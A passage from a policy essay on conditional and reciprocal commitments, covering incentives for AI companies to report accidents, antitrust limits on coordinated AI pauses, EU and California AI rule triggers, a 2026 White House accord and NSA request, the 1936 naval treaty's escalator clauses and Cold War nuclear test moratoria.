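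Suppose that a company must pause for 14 days if it reports an accident, and that a hidden accident has a 50 percent chance of coming to light. The penalty for hiding it must then be a pause of at least 28 days (14 ÷ 0.5), or the company can expect a shorter pause by hiding the accident than by reporting it. If the chance is 10 percent, the penalty must be at least 140 days. Outsiders could reconstruct the wiki episode because it happened on a public website. Most near misses happen inside a company, where only its employees would know about them.

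Protecting those employees is therefore probably more useful than harsher penalties. A California State Senate press release on an earlier draft of SB 53 described protection for staff who reveal evidence of critical risk, and METR's template rules out retaliation against employees who inform the authorities. Companies also need to be able to report without doing themselves much legal or reputational harm. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts its reports from public-records law and publishes only an anonymised yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

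That secrecy makes companies more willing to report accidents, but it also keeps rivals from learning about them and responding. Under the draft clause, the investigator could tell the other signatories only what kind of work to stop.

Stopping every signatory also means that a company loses less ground to competitors by reporting an accident, as under coordinated pausing. But a company far behind might not mind an accident that halts the leaders. The longer pause for the company at fault gives companies more reason to prevent accidents, but also more reason to hide them.

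Investigators face a similar pressure. METR stands by its conclusions about July but acknowledges that, while writing its report, it considered whether the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. An investigator appointed in advance would have less reason to worry about this, because the company could not refuse it access.

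## Laws and government decisions as triggers

A clause that makes every signatory stop work after one company's accident is also an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which may be illegal in the United States. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need the law to change first. Some public rules also depend on other decisions. The European Commission wanted certain AI duties to start only when technical standards were ready, and the British government wants international principles in place before it legislates.

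### Why rivals may not be free to slow down together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright ("per se"), whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because companies that all produce less can charge more.

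Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks much like an output limit, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw the pause that way, the companies would lose without getting to argue that it made anyone safer.

The safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from them. A pause that follows a failed test is also much narrower than a standing ban on bidding. But no court has ruled on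 such a pause, and the first company to attempt one would be taking a large risk.

The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The table follows Felstead's analysis of coordinated pausing, a scheme in which developers stop related work when another developer's model fails a test.

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | No | Low |
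| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Arguably, since one company's failure stops another's work | Moderate |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High, with a chance that a court condemns it outright |
| A law orders every company to pause | No, they are obeying the law | Very low |

A reciprocal pledge that one company announces publicly does not fit neatly into any row, because the company has invited its rivals to respond without signing anything. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to offer the company's main rival an end to their price war. The FTC alleged that the offer was unlawful in itself, and Valassis settled. A reciprocal pledge to slow down for safety has a similar structure, though its motive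 is better.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an agreement exists. A pledge that named OpenAI and Google DeepMind and appointed an evaluator for all of them would be far more useful than the Anthropic Institute's vague statement in June, both to those companies and to someone suing them.

Private plaintiffs who win such a case can recover three times their losses, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could cost the companies $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides to leave the companies alone.

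### What an exemption would change

The smallest step would be clearer antitrust guidance. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that until 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to work together. Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law allowed. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers. New guidelines could set out when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or the courts.

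Congress could offer more protection, and Felstead suggests borrowing from the laws that already protect joint research. Under one of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, competitors that register a joint venture face only the rule of reason and pay only actual damages. This would reduce the damages in the example from $3 billion to $1 billion. But Congress wrote the act for companies that want to make something together, so it would need rewriting to cover agreements to stop work.

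Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Felstead also considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough to give companies antitrust immunity. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not obtained the approval that the law required. The government-led coordination that Amodei wants would therefore need legal authority. The Defense Production Act already provides an antitrust defence for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements, although the Act's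 main purpose is to increase supplies.

In September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, ABC News reported. That is true of steps OpenAI could take alone, such as admitting evaluators or suspending its own training runs. But the common limits on speed in Amodei's plan require an agreement between companies, which could violate antitrust law. A company therefore has a real legal reason to hesitate before signing a mutual pause, though antitrust law is a poor excuse for neglecting its own safeguards.

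There are also good reasons not to give AI companies a broad exemption. If the three leading developers agreed to delay new models by 60 days, each could sell its existing models for longer without competing against better ones from the others. Felstead wants a narrow exemption with conditions that stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

### The European Union's moving start date

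The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Companies can most easily show that they comply by following official technical standards, but the European standards bodies were late in producing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties a fixed time after it confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available. It also proposed final dates, on which the duties would start even if the standards were not ready.

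| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Legislators' choice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | Six months after the Commission's confirmation, or December 2, 2027, if earlier | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission's confirmation, or August 2, 2028, if earlier | August 2, 2028 |

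The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the trigger from the Commission's proposal and kept the final dates because they wanted companies to know in advance when they would have to comply. Under the proposal, an employer's software supplier would not have known its deadline until the Commission acted, and might then have had only six months to prepare.

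The legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed on March 1, 2027, that the standards for hiring systems were ready, the duties would have begun on September 1, three months before the final date. A confirmation after June 2, 2027, would have made no difference, so the trigger could have helped only if the standards bodies had worked fairly quickly.

People from the companies that the rules cover help to draft the standards. If the duties had started only when the standards were ready, a company that wanted more time could have slowed the work of the drafting committees. With a fixed date, slow drafting gains a company nothing directly, but it may still help the company ask for another delay. The 2026 changes had already postponed the duties by 16 months for the first group of systems and 12 for the second, and legislators who have moved a date once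 will find it harder to refuse the next request.

### Laws that wait for other laws

California's SB 53 also has a clause that can loosen its requirements, but only those for reporting safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it breaks that standard, it also breaks California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

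This clause is stricter than the OpenAI provision that lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival's release. A public office decides whether the condition holds, a weak federal rule would not meet it, and California's own requirements return if the federal ones become weaker. The clause could also make federal guidance enforceable against a company that had chosen to follow it. "Substantially equivalent" still leaves room for argument, though less than a comparison of two companies' secret safeguards would.

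So far, little has happened that could trigger the clause in SB 53. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described Congress in September 2026 as at an impasse over AI legislation and mentioned its earlier attempts to override state AI laws. Unlike the clause, an override could cancel California's reporting rules without replacing them with anything equivalent.

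The British government has put international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

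Waiting for an agreement would let Britain base its law on rules that other countries had already accepted, and would give companies less reason to move risky work abroad. But the government has not committed to introducing a bill by any particular date if the talks drag on, so the least willing members of the G20 could delay a British law by negotiating slowly. If other governments also waited for an agreement, none of them would legislate. A British bill might do more to start a wider agreement than to obstruct one, since it would give other governments a working text and some evidence that Britain was serious.

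### The White House accord

The United States chose a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed what Duball identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, which are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from hacking into systems. An independent external auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would review the reports.

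The accord does not limit the pace of AI development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump had promised earlier the same day that the government would not limit it either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. A rival can therefore learn little from the audits the accord requires about whether a company has slowed down, unless the auditor also examines pace and publishes the findings.

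The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3 after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and by then each company will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, before any auditing has been done.

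The accord also says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, likewise described the accord as a start. But the text does not describe anything that would lead the government to propose a law, and Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. The companies therefore have little reason to fear that performing poorly would lead to one.

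A more useful version would tie legislation to the new deadlines. The administration could announce, for example, that if any of the six companies had no auditor by December 31, or if any auditor had not reported by June, it would send Congress a bill making audits compulsory. Each company would then have a reason to keep its promise and to press the others to keep theirs. The president could still fail to send the bill, or Congress could ignore it, but the public would be able to tell whether the condition had been met.

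### The request to pause cryptography research

The most direct government attempt to stop AI research in 2026 was made privately. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the New York Times reported on December 3. The request was already weeks old by then, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency also wanted any later work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

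In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had alerted the government to unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with a joint statement confirming that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and were hurrying to move their own systems to newer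 encryption by mid-2027.

The statement did not mention a pause. It defended the research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

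The two press reports make it likely that the government asked for some kind of restriction. Perhaps officials regarded confining the work to a small team as a security measure, while people at the companies regarded it as a pause. There is much better evidence that the companies protected their findings than that they stopped looking for more.

The secrecy was understandable, since an announcement would have shown other code-breakers where to look, but a secret government request is a poor trigger for anyone else's promise. If Google had pledged to stop its cryptography research once OpenAI and Anthropic stopped theirs, it could not have learned from the public record whether a request existed, what it covered, when it would end or whether either company had complied.

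VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. If so, a rival that notices a late release may mistake it for voluntary restraint and hold back too, when the company was waiting for officials and intended to release the model as soon as it could. The government could prevent this confusion by disclosing that it had delayed the model, and it would not need to say why.

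### Waiting for a law or for a rival

A promise that begins when a law takes effect is easier to check than one that depends on a rival's research, because anyone can look up the date without inspectors. The promise should refer to the day the law's duties apply, however, because that can be long after the law passes. If a company had promised in 2024 to introduce a safeguard when the EU's high-risk duties began, the expected date would have been August 2026. Those duties have since been delayed, so the safeguard would now be due in December 2027.

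Laws also apply to only some of a developer's rivals. If Anthropic promised to adopt a burdensome measure once US law required it of every frontier developer, a federal law could bind OpenAI and Google but not Chinese developers. Anthropic would need to specify in advance whether such a law would trigger the commitment.

A company waiting for a law can also lobby to delay it. Suppose the company has promised to adopt a safeguard once the law requires it, and the safeguard costs $200 million a year. If $10 million of lobbying raises the chance of a one-year delay by ten percentage points, the company saves $20 million on average, twice what it spent. A company that adopts the safeguard immediately has an incentive to speed up the law, which would make its competitors pay for one too. But it may also lobby for rules that suit its own methods, which is the regulatory capture that Sacks warned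 about.

US antitrust law makes lobbying more important. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that campaign together for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition. Three developers that privately agreed to wait 60 days before using new models would risk a lawsuit for triple damages. They would face little antitrust risk if they jointly asked Congress to impose the same wait on everyone, as Amodei's proposed law would.

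A company could make its own promise more credible by borrowing the Commission's idea of a final date. It might commit to adopting the safeguard when the law takes effect or on January 1, 2028, whichever comes first. Delaying the law past that date would then no longer postpone the company's own costs, though it would still spare its rivals the expense. If the law never came, the company would be at some competitive disadvantage, so this works best for measures it could afford to take alone.

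## The 1936 naval treaty's battleship clauses

In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of new battleships. Japan, the third-largest naval power, had walked out of the talks. The treaty therefore included a loosening clause that let its members exceed the limits if Japan did not accept them, much as OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival's release. Both limits had gone up by the middle of 1938.

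### Limits with a way out

Earlier treaties had held the American, British and Japanese fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, and Japan now demanded equality. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, argued in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that equal fleets would in practice make Japan superior, because the United States and Britain had greater needs and were more vulnerable. After Japan left, the remaining governments could give up or negotiate whatever treaty they could still get. They dropped the limits on the total size of each fleet, which only Britain and the United States still supported, and kept limits on individual ships.

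The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (New Zealand General Assembly, 1936) limited battleships to a displacement of 35,000 tons, fully equipped but without fuel, and reduced the maximum calibre of their guns from 16 inches to 14. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its width, so a 16-inch shell weighs about 50% more than a 14-inch one.

Britain had pressed for the smaller gun. According to the history site Naval Gazing (2019), the British did not believe anyone could build a balanced 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns and the speed navies now needed. Matthew Wright, in an article for Navy General Board, attributes the policy largely to cost. The two explanations are compatible, since bigger guns would have meant bigger and more expensive ships.

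Under the treaty, a battleship did not qualify as old until 26 years after its completion, so a country that kept to these limits while Japan ignored them would have had to keep the resulting ships for a long time. The members therefore included two clauses that could raise the limits.

| | Gun clause (Article 4) | Tonnage clause (Article 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 14 inches | 35,000 tons |
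| Trigger | Any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty has not agreed to the limit by April 1, 1937 | A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits |
| Arbiter | None needed | Each member judges for itself |
| Procedure | Automatic | Notice with reasons, then three months for consultation |
| New limit | 16 inches | None, unless the members agree on one |

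Article 25 could also release members from the limits on guns, aircraft carriers and submarines. Wright notes that the 45,000-ton figure for battleships came out of negotiations two years after the treaty, although it is commonly believed that the treaty itself provided for it.

Davis thought the flexibility might help the treaty survive. He told the Senate's foreign relations committee that Japan had renounced the Washington treaty because it was too rigid, and that a looser agreement "may be more enduring".

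### Guns ordered before the deadline

The gun clause's trigger was unusually clear because anyone could check on April 1, 1937, whether all five Washington powers (Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy) had agreed. But the date came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by the end of 1936.

Britain could order 14-inch guns and risk being outgunned. It could order 16-inch guns, but it would have no right to use them if Japan accepted the 14-inch limit, and ordering them would have undermined its own case for that limit. Or it could wait and lose time while Germany and Japan were building. Britain instead tried to get an early answer from Japan. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reported in December 1936 that the British had told Japan they needed a reply before the end of the year.

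In January 1937 Japan repeated that it opposed limits on types of ship without limits on numbers, but promised to consider the matter further. Hansard (1937) records Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, telling Parliament that Japan formally refused on March 27, five days before the deadline. By then Britain had begun two ships with 14-inch guns and committed itself to three more.

The United States could wait. It had begun work on two battleships but by June had not yet chosen their guns, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. It again asked the other powers to keep to 14-inch guns. Britain, France and Italy reportedly answered favourably and Japan did not, according to the Northern Advocate's *U.S. Again Tries For 14-Inch Gun Limit* (1937). The Americans then gave both ships 16-inch guns. Britain, which had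 wanted the limit most, ended up with five new battleships that carried smaller guns than their American equivalents.

An automatic trigger is therefore of little use to a party that must make an irreversible decision before the trigger can occur. A deadline of October 1, 1936, would have suited Britain much better, but would have left only six months to persuade Japan.

Japan had its own reasons to refuse. Papers Past's *Naval Building* reports that Japanese newspapers called the British request a crafty manoeuvre to either trap Japan in permanent inferiority or blame it for a new arms race. They pointed out that the limit would apply to new ships, while the United States kept three older ones with 16-inch guns and Japan had two. The complaint was partly fair, because a limit on new weapons favours whoever already has the most old ones.

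### Refusal as evidence

To apply the tonnage clause, members had to know what Japan was building. Members had to send each other their building plans every year and the details of each ship at least four months before construction began. Japan had no such duty, and the British government told Parliament that by June 1937 Japan was exchanging no naval information with Britain (Hansard, 1937).

Foreign governments had to rely on hints about Japan's battleships. In December 1936, Ambassador Grew reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build ships as large as 50,000 tons (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). The British ambassador had also told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. By early 1938, a member of Parliament was asking about ships of 43,000 tons, and Eden referred to "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was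 exceeding the limits or planned to (Hansard, 1938).

On February 5, 1938, Britain, France and the United States sent Japan separate notes asking for assurances. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of February 20. If Japan did not reply, or replied without the assurances, Britain would "be compelled to assume" that it was building or had authorised ships outside the limits.

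Japan refused a week later. In its reply, reported in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, it denied that its silence about its ships implied anything about their size. It added that a country with a smaller navy could not risk disclosing its plans, and offered to discuss limits on numbers first.

In private, France admitted that it had not been able to establish with certainty that Japan was building oversized ships. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, also conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a violation, and he thought that using Article 25 was therefore open to serious objection (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He relied instead on Japan's refusal to answer questions, which he believed definitely affected American security. But Article 25 required an oversized ship, so the refusal alone did not meet its terms.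 In its formal notice, which became public on April 1, Britain argued that it had to regard the reports of oversized ships as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

Whether that inference was fair depends on how often an innocent country would refuse to answer. Suppose Britain thought there was a 60 percent chance that Japan was building oversized ships, and a 95 percent chance that Japan would refuse to answer if it was. If an innocent Japan would also refuse half the time, out of habitual secrecy, a refusal raises the chance that Japan was building them only to 74 percent (0.57 ÷ 0.77). If an innocent Japan would refuse just one time in ten, the chance rises to 93 percent (0.57 ÷ 0.61).

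Japan had been secretive for years, which supports the lower figure, but it had good reason to deny the rumours if they were false. Grew had already observed in 1936 that if Japan meant to keep to 14-inch guns, it was obviously in its interest to tell the US Navy in time. Otherwise the Americans would build bigger guns needlessly.

Around the end of February, Japan's ambassador in London privately asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports the answer, which was fairly undemanding. Japan would have to state that it had built no ships outside the limits and had no present intention of building any during the life of the treaty, give maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn the others if its plans changed. Britain saw no objection to giving Japan similar information and did not need to publish the figures.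 Japan still gave no assurances. Secrecy was now a weaker excuse, because Japan could have answered without exposing its plans to the world, so this silence was more telling than its public refusal.

The clause was also easier to use against a country outside the treaty. Wright notes that accusing a member of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, which required solid evidence that nobody had. Japan had not signed the treaty, so members could act on their suspicions without accusing it of a breach.

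### A new ceiling

The Americans at first wanted no new limit at all, and Japan's behaviour was only one reason. By late 1937 the US Navy was considering faster battleships, and Wright reports that the first sketches were just over 49,000 tons. Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* reported in February 1938 that the navy had tested model hulls for ships of up to 46,000 tons. The trigger thus allowed the United States to do something that part of its navy already wanted.

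Article 25 required the members to consult before any of them exceeded the old ceiling and to try to keep any departures to a minimum, but it set no new ceiling. When they met in April, the French feared that American ships of unlimited size would encourage other European navies to build larger ones. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British insisted any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Britain's bilateral naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union also required it to announce a definite programme.

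The Americans accepted the principle of a tonnage limit but would not change their number. In May, Hull offered either a limit of 45,000 tons or complete freedom for everyone in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. The three governments signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on June 30, 1938, and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Britain and Germany signed a similar protocol the same day.

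The negotiations probably achieved something, since the new ceiling was about 4,000 tons below the first American sketches. Members also differed in how much of the new allowance they used. Britain told the other powers that it did not intend to exceed 40,000 tons for the present, according to Hansard (1938). The lower limit suited Britain because a 45,000-ton ship that met its requirements would have been too wide for its dockyards. France would stay at 35,000 tons unless a European country other than Britain went higher, Papers Past's *New Battleships* reported. In April, a British commentary in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Expansion* (1938) had argued that Britain had no reason to match larger American ships, because war between the two countries was inconceivable. One party can therefore loosen its limits without starting a spiral if the others do not fear it.

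When France announced its condition, Germany had already been building the *Bismarck* for two years. Germany had declared the ship at 35,000 tons, but the true figure was about 41,000. The event that would have freed France had therefore already happened, and France didn't know.

### What Japan was building

Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the notes, and its sister ship, *Musashi*, the following March.

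| | Reports and suspicions abroad | *Yamato* |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 43,000 tons in the rumour of early 1938, and up to 50,000 in the attachés' estimate of 1936 | About 64,000 tons |
| Main guns | At least 16 inches, with a report of 18-inch guns under test | 18.1 inches |

Wright gives *Yamato*'s displacement as more than 69,000 tons, but that appears to include fuel. On either figure, the three governments were right that Japan had exceeded the limits but greatly underestimated by how much. They chose a ceiling of 45,000 tons, slightly above the rumoured 43,000 and nearly 20,000 below the ship's actual displacement. They would have found it much harder to agree on that ceiling if they had known the ship's real size.

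They would also have gained nothing by waiting for proof. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the Allies could confirm its size only after the war. A battleship took around four years to build, so a country that waited until the enemy's ship was at sea would have been about four years behind. This was a good reason to let the clause apply as soon as a country outside the treaty authorised a ship, even though an authorisation is far easier to hide than a ship.

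The threat of escalation did not deter Japan. In April 1938 its naval circles said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others exceeded 35,000 tons, though by then it had two enormous ones under construction. Japan could not match the American fleet in numbers, so it hoped to compensate with individual ships that no rival could equal. The attachés in Tokyo had guessed this in 1936, when they suggested that a giant battleship might make existing types obsolete. Japan had little to fear from the clause because it would only let rivals build somewhat larger ships several years later.

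### Preservation or managed collapse

Contemporaries disagreed about what was left of the treaty. In April 1937, after Japan rejected the gun limit, a member of Parliament called the treaty's value "practically nil", and Eden replied that he would not assume that at all. Historians have also judged the period differently. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on Britain, the United States and naval limitation, dates the end of naval limitation to 1936, before either clause had taken effect. On that view, the clauses could only manage what remained of a failed system. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concludes that the naval treaties as a group generally made the United States more secure. Wright considers the increase in tonnage inevitable in many respects, because the 35,000-ton limit forced designers into too many compromises.

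The argument that these clauses preserved the treaty is strongest for its members. Without a lawful way to respond to Japan, the United States would probably have refused to sign or would have withdrawn in 1938, and the exchange of building plans would have ended too. Instead the members kept a common limit, and the Americans built their next class of battleships, the *Iowa* class, to the protocol's 45,000-ton limit. But the arrangement lasted only 14 months. On September 3, 1939, the day it went to war with Germany, Britain used a separate wartime clause to suspend all its treaty obligations (U.S. Department of State, 1939). It had laid down two 40,000-ton battleships that summer but never finished either.

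The treaty had failed to restrain Japan before its members invoked Article 25. One reason, according to Andrade, is that disarmament conferences tend to fail when countries are fundamentally antagonistic, a problem that has little to do with how clauses are drafted. Japan wanted a different balance of power in the Pacific, and no change to the permitted size of battleships would have given it one.

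## Nuclear test and missile moratoria

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union several times announced, without a treaty, that they would stop testing nuclear weapons if the other side did too. These moratoria were reciprocal pledges like those AI companies began to discuss in 2026.

### Three Cold War promises

| Promise | Stated condition | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| American halt from October 31, 1958, for a year at first | The Soviet Union does not resume testing | The promise expired on December 31, 1959, though the United States still did not test. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961 |
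| American promise of June 10, 1963, not to test in the atmosphere | Other states do not test there either | A treaty replaced it on August 5, 1963 |
| Soviet halt from August 6, 1985 | The United States joins | The United States tested on February 3, 1987, and the Soviet Union on February 26 |

The Soviet Union had made an earlier offer on March 31, 1958, days after finishing a large series of tests. It said it would stop testing but might resume if others tested. The United States had already announced its own series for that spring. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower complained that the promise came "in bold headlines" and the condition "in small type". His complaint was fair, because the Soviet Union had just finished its own tests and the American series was bound to give it grounds to resume within weeks.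 An AI company that called for a joint pause on the day it finished training a model would deserve the same suspicion.

In August Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The United States then rushed to carry out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the talks opened on October 31. A pledge between AI developers with a fixed start date could similarly encourage them to begin large training runs the week before it takes effect.

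The Soviet Union tested on November 1 and 3, so Eisenhower's exception applied almost at once. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), he pointed out that the tests had continued during the talks. He considered the United States released from its promise but kept to the halt for the time being. An automatic response would have ended the moratorium in its first week. The Soviet Union did not test again for nearly three years.

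By 1960 few of the moratorium's original terms remained. Eisenhower had let the American promise expire and declared the country free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption first. The Soviet Union had said it would not test unless Western powers did. France, which took no part in the talks, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and cited the French tests among its reasons.

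The Soviet Union then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. Preparing so many tests must have taken months, and seismometers could not detect the preparations. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

President John F. Kennedy's promise of June 1963 covered only atmospheric tests, and he called it no substitute for a treaty. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* notes. Each side could detect such tests with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the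 Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

The treaty was also more durable when a country outside it tested nuclear weapons. China's first atmospheric test, in October 1964, would have released the United States from Kennedy's promise as he had worded it. Under the treaty, the United States would have had to withdraw formally before it could resume atmospheric testing, and it stayed in.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, began the third halt on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that nobody could verify a ban well enough, and that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev repeatedly extended the halt while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In the summer of 1986, the Soviet government let scientists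 working with an American environmental group set up seismometers near its main test site. This partly answered the objection about verification, but the administration kept its policy because its need for tests did not depend on verification.

For well over a year, the Soviet Union did not resume nuclear testing, although each American test gave it grounds to do so. In December 1986 it announced that it would resume after the first American test of 1987. Because the announcement was public, extending the moratorium again would have been embarrassing, and the Soviet Union tested 23 days after the Americans did.

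### A law that permits but does not compel

The Soviet Union stopped testing again in October 1991, and this time Congress responded. On August 3, 1992, the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a nine-month pause, followed by up to 15 tests for safety and reliability, and an end to all American tests after September 30, 1996. These figures come from *Nuclear Testing Ban*, a record of the vote by LCV, an environmental campaign group. President George H. W. Bush signed the final measure that autumn. The United States had just held its last test, on September 23, and conducted none of the 15 the measure allowed.

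If a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after the 1996 date, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted", according to Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 6121 (Testing of nuclear weapons)*. The United States has not resumed testing, although India met that condition in May 1998, Pakistan did so later that month, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

According to LCV, under the Senate's version only a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that had replaced the Soviet Union, would have lifted the ban. That ban would probably still apply, because Russia has never openly tested. Under the final law, a test by any foreign state could lift the ban, including those by India and Pakistan, which had little to do with the United States. The law also has no condition for restoring the ban, so it did not return when the two countries stopped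 testing. Congress rewrote the section in 2013, long after the trigger had occurred, but kept the sentence containing it, according to the notes in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018).

The law allowed the United States to test, but it had little reason to do so. It has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, while China has carried out 45. If each country held ten more, China's total would grow by over a fifth and the United States' by less than 1 percent. Test counts are a crude measure of knowledge, but the experts Losey (2025) interviewed in *Experts* made the same argument, that American tests would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up.

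A law that compelled a response might have required the president to test within a year of any foreign test. That threat would have been more believable, but it would have forced the United States to test in 1999 because of a rivalry in South Asia, and perhaps to start a wider round of testing that it did not want. It would also have let any country with one bomb end the American moratorium. But a law that only permits a response, as the 1992 law did, deters very little. Nothing suggests that India, Pakistan or North Korea hesitated because of it.

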